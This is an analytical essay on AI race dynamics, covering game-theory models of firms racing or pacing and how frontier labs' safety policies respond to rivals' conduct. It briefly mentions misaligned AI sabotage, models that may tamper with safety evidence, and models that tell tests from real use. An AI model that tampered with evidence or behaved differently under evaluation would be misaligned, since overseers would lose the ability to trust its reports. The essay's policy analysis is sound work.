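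In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change speed at any time. Its capability, A, is the progress it has made so far. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. The threshold could represent the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared.

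There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm rises above it, both face a risk of disaster, and this risk increases, or at least never falls, as the leader moves further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, A is the firm's own capability and B is its rival's. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

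Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If they pace themselves, both advance at speed g and never face any danger. Their profits grow at rate g(α − β), and they discount future profits at rate r. As a multiple of current profits, the value of pacing forever is

P = 1/(r − g(α − β))

If they both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. With a constant hazard λ, meaning a fixed rate of disaster per unit of time, the value of racing forever is

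R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

In the full model the hazard can grow as the firms move further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount. Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when P ≥ R, which requires

r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + effective hazard

The r on each side cancels, leaving

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

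The firms prefer to slow down together if the danger they avoid is at least as large as the growth in profits they give up.

Suppose, as an invented example, that g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, with time measured in years. The cutoff is then a hazard of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per year, which means about a 9.5% chance of disaster within a year. If r is 0.3, pacing is worth 5 times current yearly profits. Racing is worth 6.7 times current yearly profits at a hazard of 0.05, the same 5 times at 0.1, and 3.3 times at 0.2.

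This condition shows only which joint future the firms would prefer. Fudenberg and Koh use two equilibrium cutoffs to determine whether the firms would stick to it. The lower cutoff equals the threshold in this condition, (1 − g)(α − β). Compared with a joint race, a firm that abandons pacing and races forever faces the same danger, because its own technology sets the frontier, and earns at least as much, because its rival can never be ahead. So either firm will break away if a joint race is worth more than pacing, but if pacing is worth more, each can deter the other by threatening to race in response.

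The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, determines whether a race can last. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed for a while, it avoids the danger but gives up profit growth at rate (1 − g)α. Above the cutoff, slowing briefly is worthwhile for the leader even if the rival never slows down. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, which keeps α − β at 0.2, the upper cutoff is 0.25.

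| Effective hazard in the example | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing only |
| From 0.1 to 0.25 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing only |

The middle range resembles the stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different parameters, in which a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If both then pace, the result is permanent safety. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets a value of 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. A firm that expects its rival to keep racing will therefore race too, even though the difference is only about 1.5%.

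In the lowest range, both firms prefer the joint race, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Their interests conflict with those of everyone else who would suffer from a disaster.

In the model, if the firms are level and only one slows down, the other still sets the frontier and the danger is unchanged. A leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up. But if the leader is already above the threshold, the risk continues during a pause until safety catches up. If safety is too far behind, the firms would lose so much by waiting that they would rather race, even when they would have slowed down from a safer starting point.

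Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by keeping to a safe pace. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.1. With a constant hazard of 0.15, the firms could previously have settled into either racing or pacing, but now only pacing is stable. If the hazard grows with distance, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the overall effect still favors pacing, as long as the hazard does not grow at an accelerating rate. Racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

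### Hidden progress and trust

So far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately, so neither can gain a lead. Real companies develop models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay L before a rival can see a new model. A firm that secretly races during this delay gains a lead of (1 − g)L and keeps it even if its rival then races too.

In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay L is short enough. With the numbers used above and a constant hazard of 0.15, the limit is about 22 months. With a hazard of 0.11, barely above the lower cutoff, it is about four months. If the delay is longer, the firms are in a true prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer mutual pacing but each would cheat. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay.

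Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could gain by letting an outside evaluator track their internal progress. But Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy, which may make such openness less likely. Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that a hidden system creates no danger until its release. This is optimistic, because a company could lose control of a system it never released.

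*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh finished two months earlier, examines trust more closely. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger comes from pushing the technology further, so stopping removes all future risk. If both firms are rational and each sees immediately when the other stops, they stop before the technology passes a definite limit. If they learn this too slowly, they may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

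Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm fears its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. In a simplified version of the model, the firms always race to disaster if trust is low. With intermediate trust they may stop immediately or race to disaster, and with high trust two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can backfire at intermediate trust, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's decision may prefer to let the rival stop first, and the race continues if both firms do this.

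These results seem to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information increases danger, but the models differ in whether players can respond to each other. Armstrong's teams make a single choice, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react to what they see their rivals do, which makes their threats and promises believable.

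### Racing at an expected loss

Tan is more pessimistic. He models the last moment of a race, when either of two players could deploy artificial general intelligence. Let V be the value of a safe system, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and I the cost of building the system. If the winner takes everything, the player who deploys first (the leader) can expect

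πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other player (the follower) can expect

−(1 − π)D

The follower gets no prize but suffers the same catastrophe. The catastrophe term therefore cancels out when a player compares the leader's payoff with the follower's, so the player deploys whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be. But deploying has a positive expected value for the leader only when πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the gap between these two conditions the "suicide region".

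Suppose, with invented numbers, that π is 0.8, I is 8 and D is 200. A player deploys first if V exceeds 10, but expects to gain only if V exceeds 60. When V is 30, the leader expects to lose 24 and the follower expects to lose 40, so each hurries to lead. Doubling D to 400 leaves the deployment threshold at 10 but raises the break-even value to 110, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region.

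A player that considers itself safer than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Suppose it expects its own system to be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 200, deploying first lowers its expected loss by 0.1 × 200, or 20. That is more than the cost of building the system, so it would deploy even if the system had no commercial value. Both players may reason this way, although at least one of them must be wrong about being the safer one.

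Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that firms can race at an expected loss, which happens in their model above a critical market size. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. The authors conclude that spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and increases the risk.

Tan's conclusion differs from Fudenberg and Koh's mainly in what happens when a player waits. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy instead, immediately and with the same chance of disaster, so waiting prevents nothing. If the rival waited too, both players in the example would get 0 instead of losing 24. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the size of the catastrophe does deter an attack.

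Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way and that the opponent's acceleration is the default. That may be true in the last hours before a deployment, but it is less convincing over months or years, when companies can see some of what their rivals do and change their plans. Tan also assumes that the loser gets nothing, whereas a firm that falls behind in Fudenberg and Koh's model earns less but stays in business. If Tan's players split the prize equally, neither would have any reason to deploy first.

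Fudenberg and Koh's firms may show restraint because, in their model, restraint can prevent the loss. The severity of the disaster does not explain the disagreement with Tan, since these firms lose only their future profits, while the loss to Tan's players can be arbitrarily large.

### How well the models fit real companies

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms and Tan models two countries, but the real race has more competitors, in both America and China. Fudenberg and Koh argue that the reasoning in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms if each can see the others stop. Tan expects the catastrophe term to cancel out with any number of players. Neither addresses a race in which some firms can see each other and others work in secret. In that case, one hidden competitor could give everyone a reason to race.

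In the worked example, the players also agree on how large the danger is. AI researchers disagree widely about this, and developers probably do too. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.05 and the other believes it is 0.2. The first prefers to race whatever the second does, so the second cannot get the joint pacing it wants. Real firms also cannot see where the safety threshold lies. They might cross it without noticing, or race because they wrongly believe they are still below it.

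In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. Real companies do much of the safety research themselves, so a company can affect how much it and its rivals give up by holding back. It may also learn things about safety from advanced AI models that it could not have learned from weaker ones. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out both possibilities, which affect whether a cautious company helps more by slowing down or by staying near the frontier.

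The assumption that firms care only about profit matters more. In the worked example, firms start to prefer pacing when the chance of disaster reaches about 9.5% a year. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than one in ten over a decade works out to at least about 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. A firm that accepted this estimate could still prefer to race, because the model counts a disaster only as the end of the firm's profits and gives no weight to other people's deaths. The cutoff is invented, but with other numbers shareholders could still tolerate a risk that is too high for the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they counted some of society's losses. But concern for other people does not always slow a company down, as Tan's saviour premium shows.

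None of these races includes a government. A government could require every company in its territory to slow down, which would remove the fear of being overtaken by a domestic rival. It could also push them to go faster. Rendall and colleagues point out that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors, and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival country seemed worse. The two payoff tables would then apply to the countries, and a government might not let a willing company hold back.

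## What companies' safety policies say about their rivals

A frontier safety policy is a company's written plan for handling the dangers of its own future models. It usually names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company will strengthen safeguards such as security, monitoring and training methods. One threshold might be the ability to help a science graduate make a biological weapon. Companies write these policies themselves and can change them.

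A company drafting a safety policy has to decide what it will do if a rival passes a threshold without safeguards. Anthropic has changed its answer twice since 2023. Promising to stop whatever its rivals do may let a more careless developer take the lead, but a company that reserves the right to follow its rivals can use that right to justify almost anything.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

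In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The only exception for the conduct of others was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions if AI would help in the defence. It would consult governments first and publish its reasons as far as possible. A commercial competitor that was merely careless would not have qualified as such an emergency.

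Anthropic widened the exception in a footnote to version 2.0, in October 2024. It said it might lower its own safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Its reasoning was that it would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the American government to regulate.

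The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy qualified this commitment only in its footnotes.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a complete rewrite from February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic bases this separation on the argument about total risk. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

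Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause when it rewrote its safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training at a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety. One executive told TIME that "unilateral commitments" made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

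The 2024 footnote already let a rival's conduct lower the standard, although Anthropic now writes that its previous policy required acceptable risk "without regard to" what other developers did. The larger change in 2026 was that Anthropic may now continue unless particular circumstances oblige it to stop, whereas previously it had to stop unless it could invoke an exception.

### What Anthropic plans to do alone

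The latest known version is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still treated it as current in mid-November. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic is considering another update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

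Anthropic's policy covers four dangers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, with separate thresholds for AI that helps people with basic training make known weapons and AI that helps well-funded teams invent new ones. The third is sabotage by misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily. The fourth is automated research that speeds up technical progress enough to threaten international security. For each, Anthropic lists its own plans beside its recommendations for the industry.

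Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans differ most on automated research. It recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that nobody, including a leading state or the company's own chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that its models are unlikely to cause one on their own, allowing for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic's own plans are mostly activities that a company could complete and still be unable to make the argument. It will fund ambitious security research, record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for problems, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the findings with outside review.

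For this threshold, Anthropic recommends a security standard for the industry that Anthropic itself has probably not reached. The standard corresponds roughly to the fourth of RAND's five security levels, while the Financial Times investigation mentioned earlier placed Anthropic at or slightly below the third.

Anthropic publishes dated targets for its own work in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes them as public goals on which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that it had met two of them by launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. A harder goal was to find jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*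 (2026), it did so in October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared against the programme's results from April to September. These are useful safeguards, but Anthropic chose the goals and judged the results.

### When Anthropic may point to its rivals' risk

Anthropic's safety policy requires it to publish a Risk Report on its models and safeguards every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits justify the risks. In this explanation Anthropic may use "marginal risk analysis", which the policy defines as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems.

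The word "unavoidably" implies that the rivals' risk is fixed, although in most models of racing, rivals respond to what a company does. If Anthropic's own progress pushes them to hurry, Anthropic causes some of the risk it counts as unavoidable. It is also unclear whether anyone can measure added risk well enough for such an argument.

Anthropic must provide extra information if it judges that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and if it relies even partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must then address four topics:

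1. What it knows about how its present and future models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors.
2. How those comparisons affected its assessment of the risk.
3. What benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including benefits to its safety research and policy work.
4. What it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers.

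The last topic keeps part of Anthropic's offer, in the 2024 footnote, to lobby for regulation if it lowered its safeguards. But Anthropic now only has to report the steps it took, and the policy sets no minimum for them.

Relying on marginal risk can also change who must approve a Risk Report. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who help choose its directors. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. If it plays only a minor role, Anthropic must discuss the four topics but needs no extra approval. Anthropic decides whether the role is major or minor.

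Anthropic says that in every Risk Report it will acknowledge when it believes a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. A company that followed this rule and believed its absolute risk was significant would have to say so, though it would not have to give a number. It could not publish only its marginal risk, as the newcomer in the earlier example could.

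### When competitors' conduct obliges Anthropic to act

In an appendix, Anthropic describes three situations in which it promises to respond to its competitors in a particular way. Two of them involve "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

Either of two developments would cross that threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress could double in pace, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the earlier rate. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for much of it and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

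| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safeguards | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delays if needed |
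| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The first promise resembles what the leading firm does in Fudenberg and Koh's example, slowing down until its rival catches up. But clear evidence is hard to get about models that competitors are developing in secret. The leading American companies are also so closely matched that Anthropic could rarely be sure nobody else would soon reach the same level.

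The second promise depends on the least careful competitor, because Anthropic is released from it if even one competitor close to the threshold cannot make the required argument. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four such competitors and that each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make the argument. The chance that all four could is only 41%.

This leaves out the case that worries people most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is reckless. Only the third promise could apply in that case, and it does not require a delay. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

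In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that Anthropic may extend the delay but will continue smaller-scale research during it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general halt neither feasible nor desirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

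The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down when its policy does not require it to. But a rival deciding whether to slow down too would have more confidence in a promise than in a voluntary choice that Anthropic may not repeat.

### Whether Anthropic has relied on marginal risk

Anthropic published two Risk Reports under the new policy between February and August 2026. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), distinguishes marginal from absolute risk but defines absolute risk unusually, as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If a company's own risk were 1% (an invented figure) and the industry consisted of four such developers with independent risks, the company would report an industry-wide risk of 3.9%, so this test is stricter than looking at one company alone.

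In February, Anthropic rated all four dangers as low or very low. It concluded that the benefits to society of continuing its work outweighed the risks, because the work kept it in a position to do beneficial things, such as making safer practices practical and informing the world about AI. This argument did not depend on rivals being dangerous anyway.

In the second report, published in August, two of the four ratings had risen, but neither was above "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes Anthropic's decision to discuss both absolute and marginal risk again. The extra duties begin only when Anthropic considers the industry-wide absolute risk high, and by its own ratings this had not happened. Although both reports discuss marginal risk, neither contains any sign that Anthropic has used its rivals' behaviour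 as grounds for accepting a high risk.

That finding is only as reliable as the ratings. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The August report also disclosed a lapse in the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. They had not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms for eleven months, and about 50,000 people had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it called the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" in February, and it later raised that rating for the period. A company that underestimates its absolute risk will also fail to notice when that risk is high enough that it ought to be justifying it.

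The rating for automated research may be the first to test the rule. Zinner reports that Anthropic told American financial regulators on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

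Anthropic had been close to the threshold for some time. It wrote in August that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic will now have to explain in later reports whether its safeguards have kept up, although crossing a threshold does not by itself mean that the risk is high. It has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check when the danger might arrive.

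### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, tell the public what it is doing, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

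OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic's 2024 footnote also covered a developer about to pass a threshold. OpenAI's clause also requires the company to stay more protective than its rival. If two companies both adopted it, they could not take turns undercutting each other, because each would have to remain the more protective of the two. But a third company with no policy could still lead both to lower their standards, since each would only have to be more protective than the least protective company.

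The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each company would apply it to its own decision. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each loosened their safeguards and added half a percentage point of risk. Each might judge its own increase too small to be meaningful, even though together they would add 2.5 points.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework drew a similar division a year before Anthropic did. It recommends some safeguards to the whole industry, on the grounds that they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. Google DeepMind says that its own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. This condition makes most sense for safeguards against theft. If Google DeepMind protects its model's weights and a competitor leaves an equally capable model poorly guarded,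 a thief can steal the competitor's instead. The condition makes much less sense for alignment, because a safeguard that keeps Google DeepMind's own model from pursuing unintended goals removes one source of catastrophe whatever other developers do.

Meta includes a comparison with rivals in its threshold for stopping development. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if it could not reduce that risk enough. On a natural reading, a model does not uniquely enable a scenario if people can already get the same ability from a rival's model. If Meta and a competitor have both built models that could help someone start a pandemic, Meta's model may pass the test once the competitor releases its own, even though Meta's model has not changed.

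OpenAI would have to announce that it was relaxing its safeguards because of a rival's release. Anthropic would have to explain such a decision and might need its board's approval. Meta could reach a similar result by finding that its model had not crossed the threshold, and the public might never learn that a rival's release was the reason.

All three texts date from 2025, and companies often revise such documents. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

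### The dispute over the dropped promise

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and pushed for the new version of its policy, defended it the day it came out. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

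He also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. If that finding can force a company to stop work, the people who decide are under pressure to conclude that the model falls just short. They can be more candid about the danger if the finding doesn't force a stop.

Anthropic's record gives this argument some support. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the old thresholds for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. In November, under the new policy, it declared its threshold met before any existing model had crossed it. But the announcement came in a filing for a planned share sale, and companies have legal reasons to disclose risks to investors, so the new policy may not fully explain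 it. It is also easier to admit that a threshold has been crossed when the admission has fewer consequences.

The same events support the critics' complaint that Anthropic withdrew its promise just as it began to constrain the company. The old policy already had a threshold for AI that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic had kept that policy, it might have faced a difficult choice by November. Nobody can be sure, because the definitions have changed and Anthropic might have had the necessary safeguards ready or invoked the policy's footnote.

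In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change in advance, since it was not going to keep its promise. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes future trust and coordination harder, both between companies and with governments. A reader made a similar complaint in the comments on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post, saying that Anthropic employees had told him in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he considered consistent. Another reader disputed that exception, noting that Karnofsky had once written a report in favour of "if-then commitments", in which a company promises particular safeguards if its models gain particular abilities.

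The footnotes are a fair answer to anyone who claims that Anthropic had made an unconditional promise, but a weaker one to people who heard from employees that the promise was unconditional, especially if they joined or supported Anthropic because of it.

In a second post on the new policy, Zvi describes it as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He correctly adds that if Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are what it would take to keep everyone safe, then anything less from Anthropic is not enough. Following the recommendations would reduce Anthropic's own absolute risk even if its rivals ignored them. Competition may explain why Anthropic will not promise to follow them, but the people exposed to its systems still bear the extra risk.

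In GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund give their own views, which are mixed. They think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. They also value the Risk Reports and the Roadmap for making the company more open, although both still rely largely on what it chooses to say about itself. Their main worry is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They think the new version's effect will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how its competitors react.

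Some of the new rules do require outside review. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic removes important information from the public version, at least one outside organisation with no financial stake in Anthropic must read a fuller version and publish an assessment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer and can request further reviews. About once a year, another outside party must check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

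Anthropic can still change the rules again. Its board can approve a new version after consulting the trust, even without the trust's consent, and the company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. A competitor that slowed down because it trusted a promise in the appendix might therefore get no warning before Anthropic withdrew that promise.

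## Testing the claim that a company adds little risk

When a company relaxes a safeguard because a rival has none, it usually argues that the change adds little risk. Added risk is a difference between two situations, so the claim has no definite meaning until the company states its baseline. The same model can add a lot of risk compared with one baseline and almost none compared with another.

The idea of judging added risk spread in AI policy partly through a debate about open-weight models. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argued that the critical question was how much risk such models add compared with closed models or earlier technologies. They thought the evidence was still quite limited.

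Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for assessing the risk of misuse in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst should identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, show how much risk open models add, assess how easily people could defend against that added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties. For example, a model that gives facts about a pathogen adds little risk if Wikipedia already gives them. They checked seven earlier analyses against this list and found that five had left out at least one step.

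### One model, four baselines

Suppose a company is about to release a model that could help people make a biological weapon. The chance of a major biological attack would be 2% a year with this model on the market. The table compares that figure with four baselines. All the numbers are invented.

| Baseline | Chance of an attack per year | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| People today without AI | 0.5% | 1.5 points |
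| The world in 2023 | 0.4% | 1.6 points |
| The company's previous model | 1.6% | 0.4 points |
| A rival's current model | 1.9% | 0.1 points |

The company could truthfully report that its model adds 1.6 percentage points, or that it adds 0.1.

The comparison with unaided people shows how much AI helps an attacker. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with estimates for attackers who get no significant benefit from AI, then calculates how much the risk rises if all of them use it fully. Such comparisons depend on good information about the people. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human baselines in AI evaluations need more rigour and transparency. If the volunteers in a trial give up sooner than a determined terrorist would, the model will look more helpful than it is.

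In the example, the world of 2023 is slightly safer than today's world would be without AI, because laboratory equipment has become cheaper since then. The model did not cause that part of the increase in risk. The advantage of an earlier date is that no company can change it.

Comparing a model with the company's previous one shows whether the upgrade increases risk, but finding no increase is reassuring only if the previous model was acceptable. Comparing it with a rival's model shows what the release would change now. This gives the smallest figure in the table, but only while the rival's model remains available. If the rival withdrew it and the baseline fell to 1.6%, the same release would add four times as much risk.

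Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate a "pre-AI" baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same inconsistency.

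Stating an increase in risk relative to the existing risk can also confuse readers. In the example, adding 0.1 percentage points to a 1.9% risk raises it by about 5%, but that figure doesn't show how large the danger is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

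### What a company would have to establish

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined the use of a rival's model as the baseline in a brief that GovAI published that October. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety policies referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly. Some of those policies have changed since, but a company that wants to lower its safeguards on these grounds still has to establish three things:

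1. The rival's model has the dangerous capability.
2. The rival's safeguards are weaker than its own.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

To judge a rival's capability, a company needs test results it can compare with its own, but even its own model may be hard to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results less reliable. A company usually knows even less about a rival's model. It may have to rely on announcements that exaggerate the model's performance or describe different tests, although companies have sometimes collaborated on evaluations.

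The dangerous mistake here is to overestimate the rival. Believing that an equally capable unguarded model was already available, the company would lower its own safeguards and release the first such model itself.

Comparing a company's safeguards with a rival's requires a list of the rival's measures and evidence of how well they work. Rivals keep some measures secret for commercial or security reasons, and others don't show in a model's behaviour. Two companies may also use different techniques that protect equally well, and there is no common scale for comparing them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' policies, found none that set a measurable standard for safeguards on a released model, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

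In this case, the dangerous mistake is to underestimate the rival's safeguards. Suppose two companies each stop 99% of dangerous requests, but each sees only some of the other's measures and believes the other stops only 95%. If each relaxes its own safeguards to match, both will stop only 95%. Five times as many dangerous requests will then get through, even though the companies were equally careful to begin with.

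To show that total risk would barely change, a company has to decide how large an increase would matter and predict how attackers, users and other companies would respond. The review found that most of the twelve companies used vague terms such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less for monitoring dangers outside their own models, such as attackers' growing abilities. A company that doesn't monitor those dangers has little basis for a claim about total risk.

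If a company had an independent 90% chance (again an invented figure) of being right about each of the three points, it would have only a 73% chance of being right about all of them. Errors are also likely to favour lower safeguards, because a company under competitive pressure has reason to overrate its own protections and underrate its rival's.

### Why misuse and loss of control differ

The argument for matching a careless rival is strongest when the risk is misuse. A criminal may need only one unguarded model, so a second may add little risk. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this to be true, assuming the two models are equally capable.

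- The criminal must know about the rival's model. Some people may know only the most famous chatbots, or may not realise that any model could help them.
- The criminal must be able to switch to it easily. An open-weight model may require computing equipment and technical skill that a commercial chatbot does not.
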